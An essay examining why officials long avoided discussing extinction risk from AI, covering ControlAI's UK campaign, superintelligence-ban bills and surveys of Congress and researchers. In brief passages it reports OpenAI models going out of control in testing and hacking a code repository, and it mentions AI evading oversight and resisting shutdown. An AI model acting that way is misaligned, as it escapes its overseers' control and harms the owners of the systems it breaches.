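If one in three of about 70 lawmakers had signed, ControlAI had roughly two dozen supporters by mid-May 2025. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported more than 100 that December, and the group still reported over 100 in February 2026. It had 125 by 5 May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported more than 125 in late July.

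In Granovetter's model, each signature should make the next one easier, so support should keep speeding up. ControlAI gained about four or five supporters a month before May 2025, about 11 a month from May to December, and about five a month after that. This doesn't look like a cascade. The campaign may have signed up the most receptive people first, and by 2026 it was also using its meetings to ask for an outright ban, which was a harder request. The number of briefings its small team could hold probably affected the pace more than any sudden loss of fear.

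Two volunteers, one of whom writes as lgonza, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. They count more than 160 meetings up to May 2026, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the statement signed it after a meeting, up from one in three in the first months. However, the two figures may not measure the same thing, and people who hesitated in early 2025 had had more time to decide. ControlAI had about three people doing this work. Its public supporters also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the volunteers credit with only five to ten signatures.

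The closest comparison is Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won the support of 125 lawmakers in 16 months, but 32 of them sat in the devolved legislatures, and Zero Hour's total covers only Westminster. The remaining 93 work out at about 70 a year, which is still faster. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but most of the public already agreed with it and Boris Johnson joined within ten days. By contrast, when ControlAI started, the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, the California congressman.

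The volunteers declare their conflict of interest. They belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, ControlAI commented on their draft, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. An independent evaluator might have chosen different comparisons. But ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check the most important figure, the number of supporters.

### What a signature cost

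The statement is also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. In its first sentence, signatories say that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Politicians who sign are reporting other people's opinion, as von der Leyen and Sunak did. Speaking for themselves, they say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also praise specialized AI for contributing to growth and public services. Finally, they ask the government to keep "its promise" of binding rules for the most powerful systems, so a Labour MP could sign simply to hold a Labour government to its word.

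lgonza and the other volunteer rate the request as a demanding one. That seems generous, because the statement endorses no particular bill and commits nobody to voting for anything. About half of the 93 signatories at Westminster are peers, who face no election, which leaves roughly one MP in 14. A serving minister could hardly sign a public demand that the government keep its promise, so the list can't show whether ministers were afraid to.

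Several former ministers did sign. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, as a leader of the campaign, and quotes the campaign's argument that superintelligence could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had set superintelligence aside in 2018.

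City AM and TechRepublic both covered the list as a story about regulation, and neither mentioned extinction or a robot in its headline. Any signatories who feared the treatment Boris Johnson got in 2019 did not get it from these two outlets. But one MP on a list of 100 gives a reporter much less to write about than a prime minister giving a speech.

### From a statement to a bill

Some supporters later took bigger risks than signing their names. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer said that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, then recommended *Ex Machina*, in which a robot outwits the people testing it, as "a wonderful film about all this", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*. Ten years earlier, Graham Stringer had apologized to a Commons committee before mentioning Skynet. Later in January 2026, in the debate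 in which Clement-Jones described his own alarm, another peer quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". By then, cautious politicians could quote the security services, an even safer source than a Nobel laureate.

In February the Labour peer Lord Hunt argued under his own name for a halt to the most advanced AI development (*Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and required them to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. lgonza calls the amendment the first proposed British legislation to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security.

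Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would make developing such systems a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel talked about sovereignty and infrastructure. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that "we need to take back control", echoing a slogan from the Brexit referendum.

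Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The total is not far below the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, although the two lists may overlap only partly. Asking a prime minister to outlaw a technology is a stronger commitment than quoting scientists, so this suggests that at least some of the earlier signatures were sincere.

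The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, but nothing in its answer suggests that ministers found the idea laughable. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, though bills from backbenchers rarely become law without the government's support. Ministers may have thought a ban unenforceable or bad for investment. They were also hearing much more from the industry. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, which had concentrated on backbenchers.

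Even the campaign's leading supporters have other goals. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it "could pose an existential threat to humanity". When asked, in effect, what success would look like, she wanted formal recognition of the threat and serious investment in British AI.

### Private praise in Congress

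American legislators were more guarded when asked more bluntly. Nate Soares wrote in a June 2025 MIRI essay that some members of Congress had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in private, but that none would yet do so in public. Kuran's theory predicts this kind of gap between private and public opinion. This is also one of very few reported cases involving sitting legislators and extinction specifically.

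It is hard to know how much this praise means. A private preference, in Kuran's sense, is one a person would reveal in a secret ballot, and a conversation with a book's author is not much like that. A member of Congress has good reason to be nice about the book and nothing to lose by it. Soares adds "for whatever that's worth" when he mentions the praise, and he gives neither names nor numbers. The members may have been honest with him and afraid of the public, or they may have been flattering him and have stayed silent in public because they did not share his concern.

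Soares was also asking for more than ControlAI had. His book calls for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, and its title predicts that everyone will die if that fails. A member who thought the danger was real might still have refused to be quoted on the cover.

Some members of Congress spoke openly about the subject that month. At the June 2025 hearing where Raja Krishnamoorthi played his film clip, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told a witness that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that what members had heard had "scared the hell out of many" of them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes both. Members who would say this on the record were apparently no longer very afraid of the topic, so those who declined to endorse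 the book may have been worried about its demands or its authors.

### Counting members

By mid-2026, 40 sitting members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay gives a doubling time of about five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period. At that rate, even a count of one in early 2023 would have grown to well over 100 by mid-2026. Going from about five members to 40 takes three doublings, which over more than three years is roughly one a year. The head of CeSIA, who wrote the essay, counts only about three members who push for safety even when it puts them at some disadvantage.

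*What Washington says about AGI*, an analysis from January 2026, covers all of Congress. Its author had Anthropic's Claude search the web for each member's public statements on AI. An OpenAI model then scored how seriously members took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to all humanity, and how much they talked about China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, though the search could easily have missed a member who had spoken only at a local meeting. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy and admits prompting an AI to write much of the code.

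The 151 lawmakers who had said nothing of substance about AI are poor evidence that fear of ridicule kept lawmakers quiet, because the search covered every AI topic, including ones like jobs that nobody would laugh at them for discussing. They were probably busy with other things.

Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and at least six of those treated it mainly as a race with China. Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, said that "maybe humankind would've been better off" without the discovery, but added that "the cat's out of the bag" and the question was who would win. He expressed regret on humanity's behalf without embarrassment, but thought all he could do was compete. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, addressed the stigma directly, saying that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept as people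 may have thought".

Three of the members most worried about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their training may have convinced them that the danger was real, or it may have kept them from looking foolish when they said so. Beyer said he did not "want to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

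The analysis found no party divide over whether members took AGI seriously, though most of those very worried about a risk to humanity were Democrats. A reporter who built a separate database of members' statements and bills found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more safeguards and Republicans mostly wanting fewer (NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*). Both can be true because a Republican can expect AGI soon and still oppose regulating it. But party loyalty gives a worried Republican a reason to stay silent other than the fear of sounding like science fiction.

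Before 2023, no one made counts like these or asked large numbers of legislators to sign a statement about extinction, so it is impossible to know whether a third of the British parliamentarians briefed in 2016 would have signed one, or none. By the time campaigners asked, well-known people had already signed, and most politicians had a chatbot on their phones.

### A roundtable in April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable on AI and American power. Members brought up chatbots that handle government data, pornographic fakes of real people, and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Many were also worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had recently led the company to limit access to it.

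Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He did not apologize for the question or mention a film. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," then said the government should seriously fund AI safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records no laughter. The only reference to science fiction came from Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, who praised one company's automated factories as "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen".

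The exchange makes a good contrast with the one in the House of Commons in 2016, where a politician asked much the same question and an expert gave much the same reassurance. Still, it was one question in a long discussion. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that in ten years "the house is on fire", but he blamed Congress, which he did not trust to pass sensible safeguards in time. The roundtable was also less formal than a hearing, and other business in Congress drew more attention that day.

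### After the warnings became specific

More members spoke up in the autumn. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A few days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the industry and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen of Reuters reported that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff, and included members who rarely take a strong position on AI. Some of them may have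 been waiting for a credible insider to speak first, but Coxon's post had also spread very widely, and politicians tend to comment on what their voters are reading.

Lieu has the longest record because he signed a warning about extinction before any other sitting legislator. Signing did not commit him to much. While co-chairing a House task force on AI, he told POLITICO that "maybe we should be scared" of the most advanced models, but that he could not legislate on fear alone and needed to know which specific danger a law was meant to prevent (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control during testing and hacked into a major repository of computer code. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order dangerous AI systems shut down (Office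 of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Lieu had been willing to talk about extinction for three years, and he introduced this bill once he could name a harm and a way to stop it.

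## Was it embarrassment, or did officials not believe the warnings?

Ted Lieu was already talking about extinction in public before he introduced his kill-switch bill in 2026, so fear of ridicule can't explain the delay. Officials who said nothing before 2023 may also have had ordinary reasons. They may have trusted AI researchers who called the danger remote, seen no policy to adopt, had little incentive to plan beyond the next election or budget, or thought the harms AI was already causing mattered more.

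| Explanation | Private views before 2023 | Drafts and internal papers | Behaviour after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | Worried, or no view because nobody dared look into it | Someone cuts the danger because of how it sounds | Officials speak once respected people have spoken |
| Trust in sceptical researchers | Not worried | Drafts cite experts and match the final text | Officials change their minds when researchers do |
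| No policy to adopt | Possibly worried | Drafts describe the danger but recommend little | Officials act when someone hands them a workable measure |
| Short time horizons | Possibly worried about a distant date | Drafts leave out other distant problems too | Interest grows as forecasts get shorter |
| Present harms first | More worried about bias, privacy or jobs | Drafts concentrate on harms with evidence behind them | Officials still put present harms first |

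Hardly any drafts or diaries on the subject are public, so most of the evidence concerns behaviour after 2023, when the two explanations' predictions are hardest to tell apart. Even a clear gap between officials' private and public views would not prove that fear of ridicule caused it, because officials who hid a worry to prevent panic would leave the same evidence. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage in that year's White House report that likened AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew better and wrote it "to avoid alarming the public", but he had no evidence for this.

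### What researchers told the White House

The White House report is a good test of whether officials were following researchers, because the advice officials received is public. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces many of the comments. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group said that superhuman AI was decades away and "might never be realized". When White House officials wrote that general AI was at least decades off, they were repeating what the profession had told them.

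Some of the comments were also openly mocking. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Officials could therefore have found reasons to stay silent in the same comments, whether they trusted experts or feared ridicule. But the White House printed the possibility that humans might end up "extinct at worst", which officials who were very afraid of sounding like science fiction would probably have cut.

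Researchers were less united than their societies suggested. The White House report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had another survey sent to 193 AAAI fellows, asking when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

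Etzioni had not asked his respondents about threats, though. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They also cited Nick Bostrom's earlier survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, but these researchers did see something to worry about. An official who read only Etzioni's headline would still have been sincerely reassured.

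### Research grants and distant dates

The White House report concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, but it also recommended research on long-term risks. Research was most of what the worried groups were asking for, and MIRI, which was more worried about extinction than almost anyone, called the report "very promising". Bostrom's institute listed four "shovel ready" topics: how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is scarce, how to interrupt it without it resisting, how to stop it from taking its goals too literally, and how to teach it what people value. A government could fund all of this without passing a law or making a speech, so an official who fully believed the warnings might have done nothing more visible than add a line to a research budget.

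That supports the view that officials lacked a policy to adopt, although embarrassment may have helped cause the shortage of proposals, since people who avoid a subject don't draft laws about it. The few proposals that existed, such as Huw Price's for a standing body, were general.

Officials can postpone a problem without dismissing it if they expect it to be decades away. In his *WIRED* interview, Barack Obama thought it prudent to watch for signs that general AI was approaching, but he imagined it arriving in three or five decades, "if ever", and expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to see it coming and work out what to do. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price co-founded, argues that political systems often give policymakers too little incentive to think about emerging or long-term problems of any kind. It also blames bureaucracies that lack technical expertise or imagination.

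Pandemics are a useful comparison because they were a familiar danger with well-known remedies. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams, who were interviewing policymakers, that public health bodies struggled to get steady funding from year to year. In late 2019 the epidemiologist feared that governments would prepare properly only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September 2001. A UN policy lead on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

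Governments neglected pandemics even though past outbreaks had killed millions and scientists agreed that the danger was real, so AI catastrophe would probably have received little attention before 2023 even if nobody had made a film about it. Still, governments had health agencies and plans for an outbreak, and most had nothing similar for superintelligence. Ridicule could explain some of that difference, but so could disbelief, or the fact that superintelligence had never existed.

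### The case for leaving it alone

Officials may also have been right to concentrate on other problems. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. He writes that until a few years ago policymakers used "AI risks" to mean "actual, proven risks". In early 2023 they were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the profits of large AI companies. He argues that executives made those problems look small by warning of extinction, and presented themselves as the only people able to control what they had built.

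Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He points out that several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none of them observed it. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning that September and praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

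His case for dealing with proven harms is stronger than his account of the industry's motives. He thinks it unlikely that executives agreed on the strategy in secret, and he cites no document showing that they intended to distract anyone. Some people in the industry also argued against focusing on extinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and three co-authors warned in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that it could keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not find that headlines about extinction distracted the public from immediate harms, although legislators have limited time and might be easier to distract. And a strategy that companies adopted in 2023 cannot explain why officials were quiet in 2016, even if it makes their silence look wiser in retrospect.

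Scholars have also criticized the quality of the arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and a tendency to define dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience. One paper assumed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". The three researchers argue that such speculation harms efforts to regulate AI's existing harms, and want researchers to study how companies and institutions actually use AI.

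An official who asked for the peer-reviewed literature might reasonably have been unimpressed. But weak papers don't refute the best arguments, which don't depend on AI being conscious. Bareis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove or disprove the catastrophe scenarios. Their review covers academic papers, not legislation, so it can't show that talk of extinction delayed any law. They also credit JD Vance's ties to technology investors with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris, where he said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

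### What four thousand researchers worry about

Few AI researchers would have put extinction first if officials had asked them what to worry about. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had posted papers on AI to take part in a survey in June and July 2024. The University College London team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. The team concluded that researchers tended to see AI as a normal technology, and said policymakers should work on harms that already concerned the public instead of speculating about future ones.

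Karanam wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She sorted most of the answers by hand and put another 4% under alignment and control. Adding the small categories for disempowerment and advanced AI would bring the total to at most about 10%, because some answers fell into more than one category. This is still a small minority, and people filling in an online questionnaire have little reason to fear ridicule. The survey therefore suggests that most researchers sincerely considered other problems more pressing.

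The University College London survey does not show that researchers thought extinction impossible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In another survey from late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers objected to that survey's question framing and its funding links with effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. The University College London team also thinks that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. But their own survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, and it asked for a single worry, which leaves out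 any others a person has.

Researchers' worries also depended on what they thought AI could become. About half of the sample considered AGI inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest. Only 2% of them worried most about hype, compared with 10% of the rest. This fits the idea that people were quiet about superintelligence because they did not expect it.

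Officials who weighed the evidence and chose to deal with proven harms had a good defence, at least given what they knew in 2016. The White House and the Lords committee could both use that defence. But it doesn't cover officials who never considered the danger, and most governments probably never did.

### Where the experts' disbelief came from

The AI researcher David Krueger suggests in *Facing ai extinction* that experts' disbelief came partly from stigma. The article appeared in *New Scientist* in April 2023, soon after the laughter at the White House briefing. Krueger recalls that before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about extinction. An official without technical training would have had even more reason to assume this.

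After ten years in the field, Krueger decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". AI had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence and worked on specific tasks such as autonomous driving instead. When people outside the field raised the danger, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant "and their worries as science fiction". In his experience, researchers often did not know the arguments.

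If Krueger is right, ridicule could have kept an official quiet without embarrassing them. The official might have asked an expert, heard that the idea was science fiction, and sincerely believed it. They would then have had no hidden worry to record in a diary and no passage to cut from a draft. The surviving evidence would suggest honest trust in experts, even though stigma had shaped the experts' advice.

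The comments sent to the White House in 2016 partly support this account. The AAAI attributed much of the alarm to prominent people "from non-AI disciplines", and the Association for Computing Machinery's group complained about "celebrity non-experts" and scenarios from science fiction. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologized for it. But stigma was not the only basis for the societies' advice. Both also gave a technical reason for their doubts, correctly noting that existing AI worked well only on narrow tasks.

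*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may have been unconcerned because they didn't know the arguments, as Krueger believes. Or they may not have read the research because they already thought the danger was imaginary.

Many researchers may have preferred to think about something else. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers and noticed an "engineering mindset", in which curiosity about how things work leaves little room for interest in how to govern them. A senior AI researcher wanted to "just not think about that stuff at all", finding it both boring and distressing, and said only a "small minority" of the field took the arguments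 about misaligned AI seriously. Another said computer scientists knew someone would have to build institutions to control their creations, but thought it was "somebody else's job".

Many of those interviewed said they were unusual among their colleagues in caring about such questions. This may simply be because people who care are more likely to agree to an interview. But Nathan and Hyams also suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, which would be pluralistic ignorance among the people officials were consulting.

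Yoshua Bengio's account of his own silence doesn't fit any of these explanations neatly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he writes that he read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger before publication and understood its argument. He doesn't mention any fear of ridicule. He thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also admits to "somehow looking the other way", because it is painful for scientists to think that their life's work might be destructive. An official who consulted him in 2019 would have heard a sincere opinion that he held partly because it was comforting.

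### Why the timing can't settle it

Officials began to speak about AI catastrophe in 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and the statement on extinction. The new systems gave officials a reason to take the danger more seriously, and the scientists' warnings made it safer to mention.

These causes are hard to separate because expected support ($S$) and private worry ($x$) add together in Kuran's simplified condition for speaking, $S + x > 1$. Suppose an official starts with $x = 0.4$ and $S = 0.3$. The total is 0.7, so the official says nothing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raise $x$ to 0.6, and the scientists raise $S$ to 0.5. The total is now 1.1, and the official makes a speech. Either change alone would have brought the total to only 0.9, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

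The warnings were also evidence of the danger. An official who learned that Hinton was frightened had both a respectable person to quote and a good reason to be frightened too. Even a daily record of who spoke when would not separate these effects, because the same announcement produced both.

A delay between ChatGPT's release and an official's first speech doesn't show that the official feared ridicule either. Bengio, one of the field's leading scientists, took all winter and much of the spring to change his mind, according to TIME. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, then became increasingly impressed, and eventually cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. A minister who spoke up in June was not obviously slower than he was.

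Earlier periods, when fewer things were changing at once, are more informative. In 2014 and 2015, Hawking, Musk and Gates all warned about superintelligence, but the public had no new AI system to try. If officials had only been waiting for famous people to go first, many should have spoken then. Instead, there were only some committee questions and a few cautious paragraphs in official reports. This counts against fear of ridicule as the main obstacle, though not decisively, because most of the famous names were not AI researchers and the press had illustrated their warnings with killer robots.

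Congressman Lieu wrote in January 2023 that AI freaked him out. ChatGPT was already available, but hundreds of scientists had not yet raised the alarm in the open letter and the extinction statement. He is only one congressman, though, and he has a computer science degree. Private emails and briefing papers from that winter would be better evidence. If they show that officials were already alarmed by ChatGPT but waited for the scientists before saying so, the ridicule explanation will look much stronger.

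### Speech without laws

Since officials began voicing concern openly, governments have so far created more institutions than laws. Britain held its summit and set up a safety institute, and governments commissioned an international report. But Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and the British government rejected the bill to ban superintelligence, though it did not treat the bill as a joke. If Kayser-Bril is right, von der Leyen quoted the warning about extinction and later weakened the AI Act. Ridicule may therefore have kept officials quiet, but their failure to act may have had another cause.

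Nathan and Hyams point out that policymakers have long accepted the science of climate change without acting decisively on it. One study they cite found that climate policy leaned towards "soft, voluntary forms of coordination". Another found that "even very well-intentioned individuals" in senior positions struggled to change much while keeping their jobs. Companies' voluntary promises about AI follow the same pattern, which can be explained without a fear of sounding like science fiction.

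However, three years is a short time to pass new laws. Congress first asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids in 1990, and NASA did not promise to double its spending on finding them until 1998. A minister who can't mention a danger is also unlikely to ask civil servants for ways to reduce it. If officials had talked openly about AI catastrophe in 2016, the slow work of drafting and testing policies could have begun seven years earlier. Judging by pandemic preparation, that work might still have been short of money when ChatGPT arrived.
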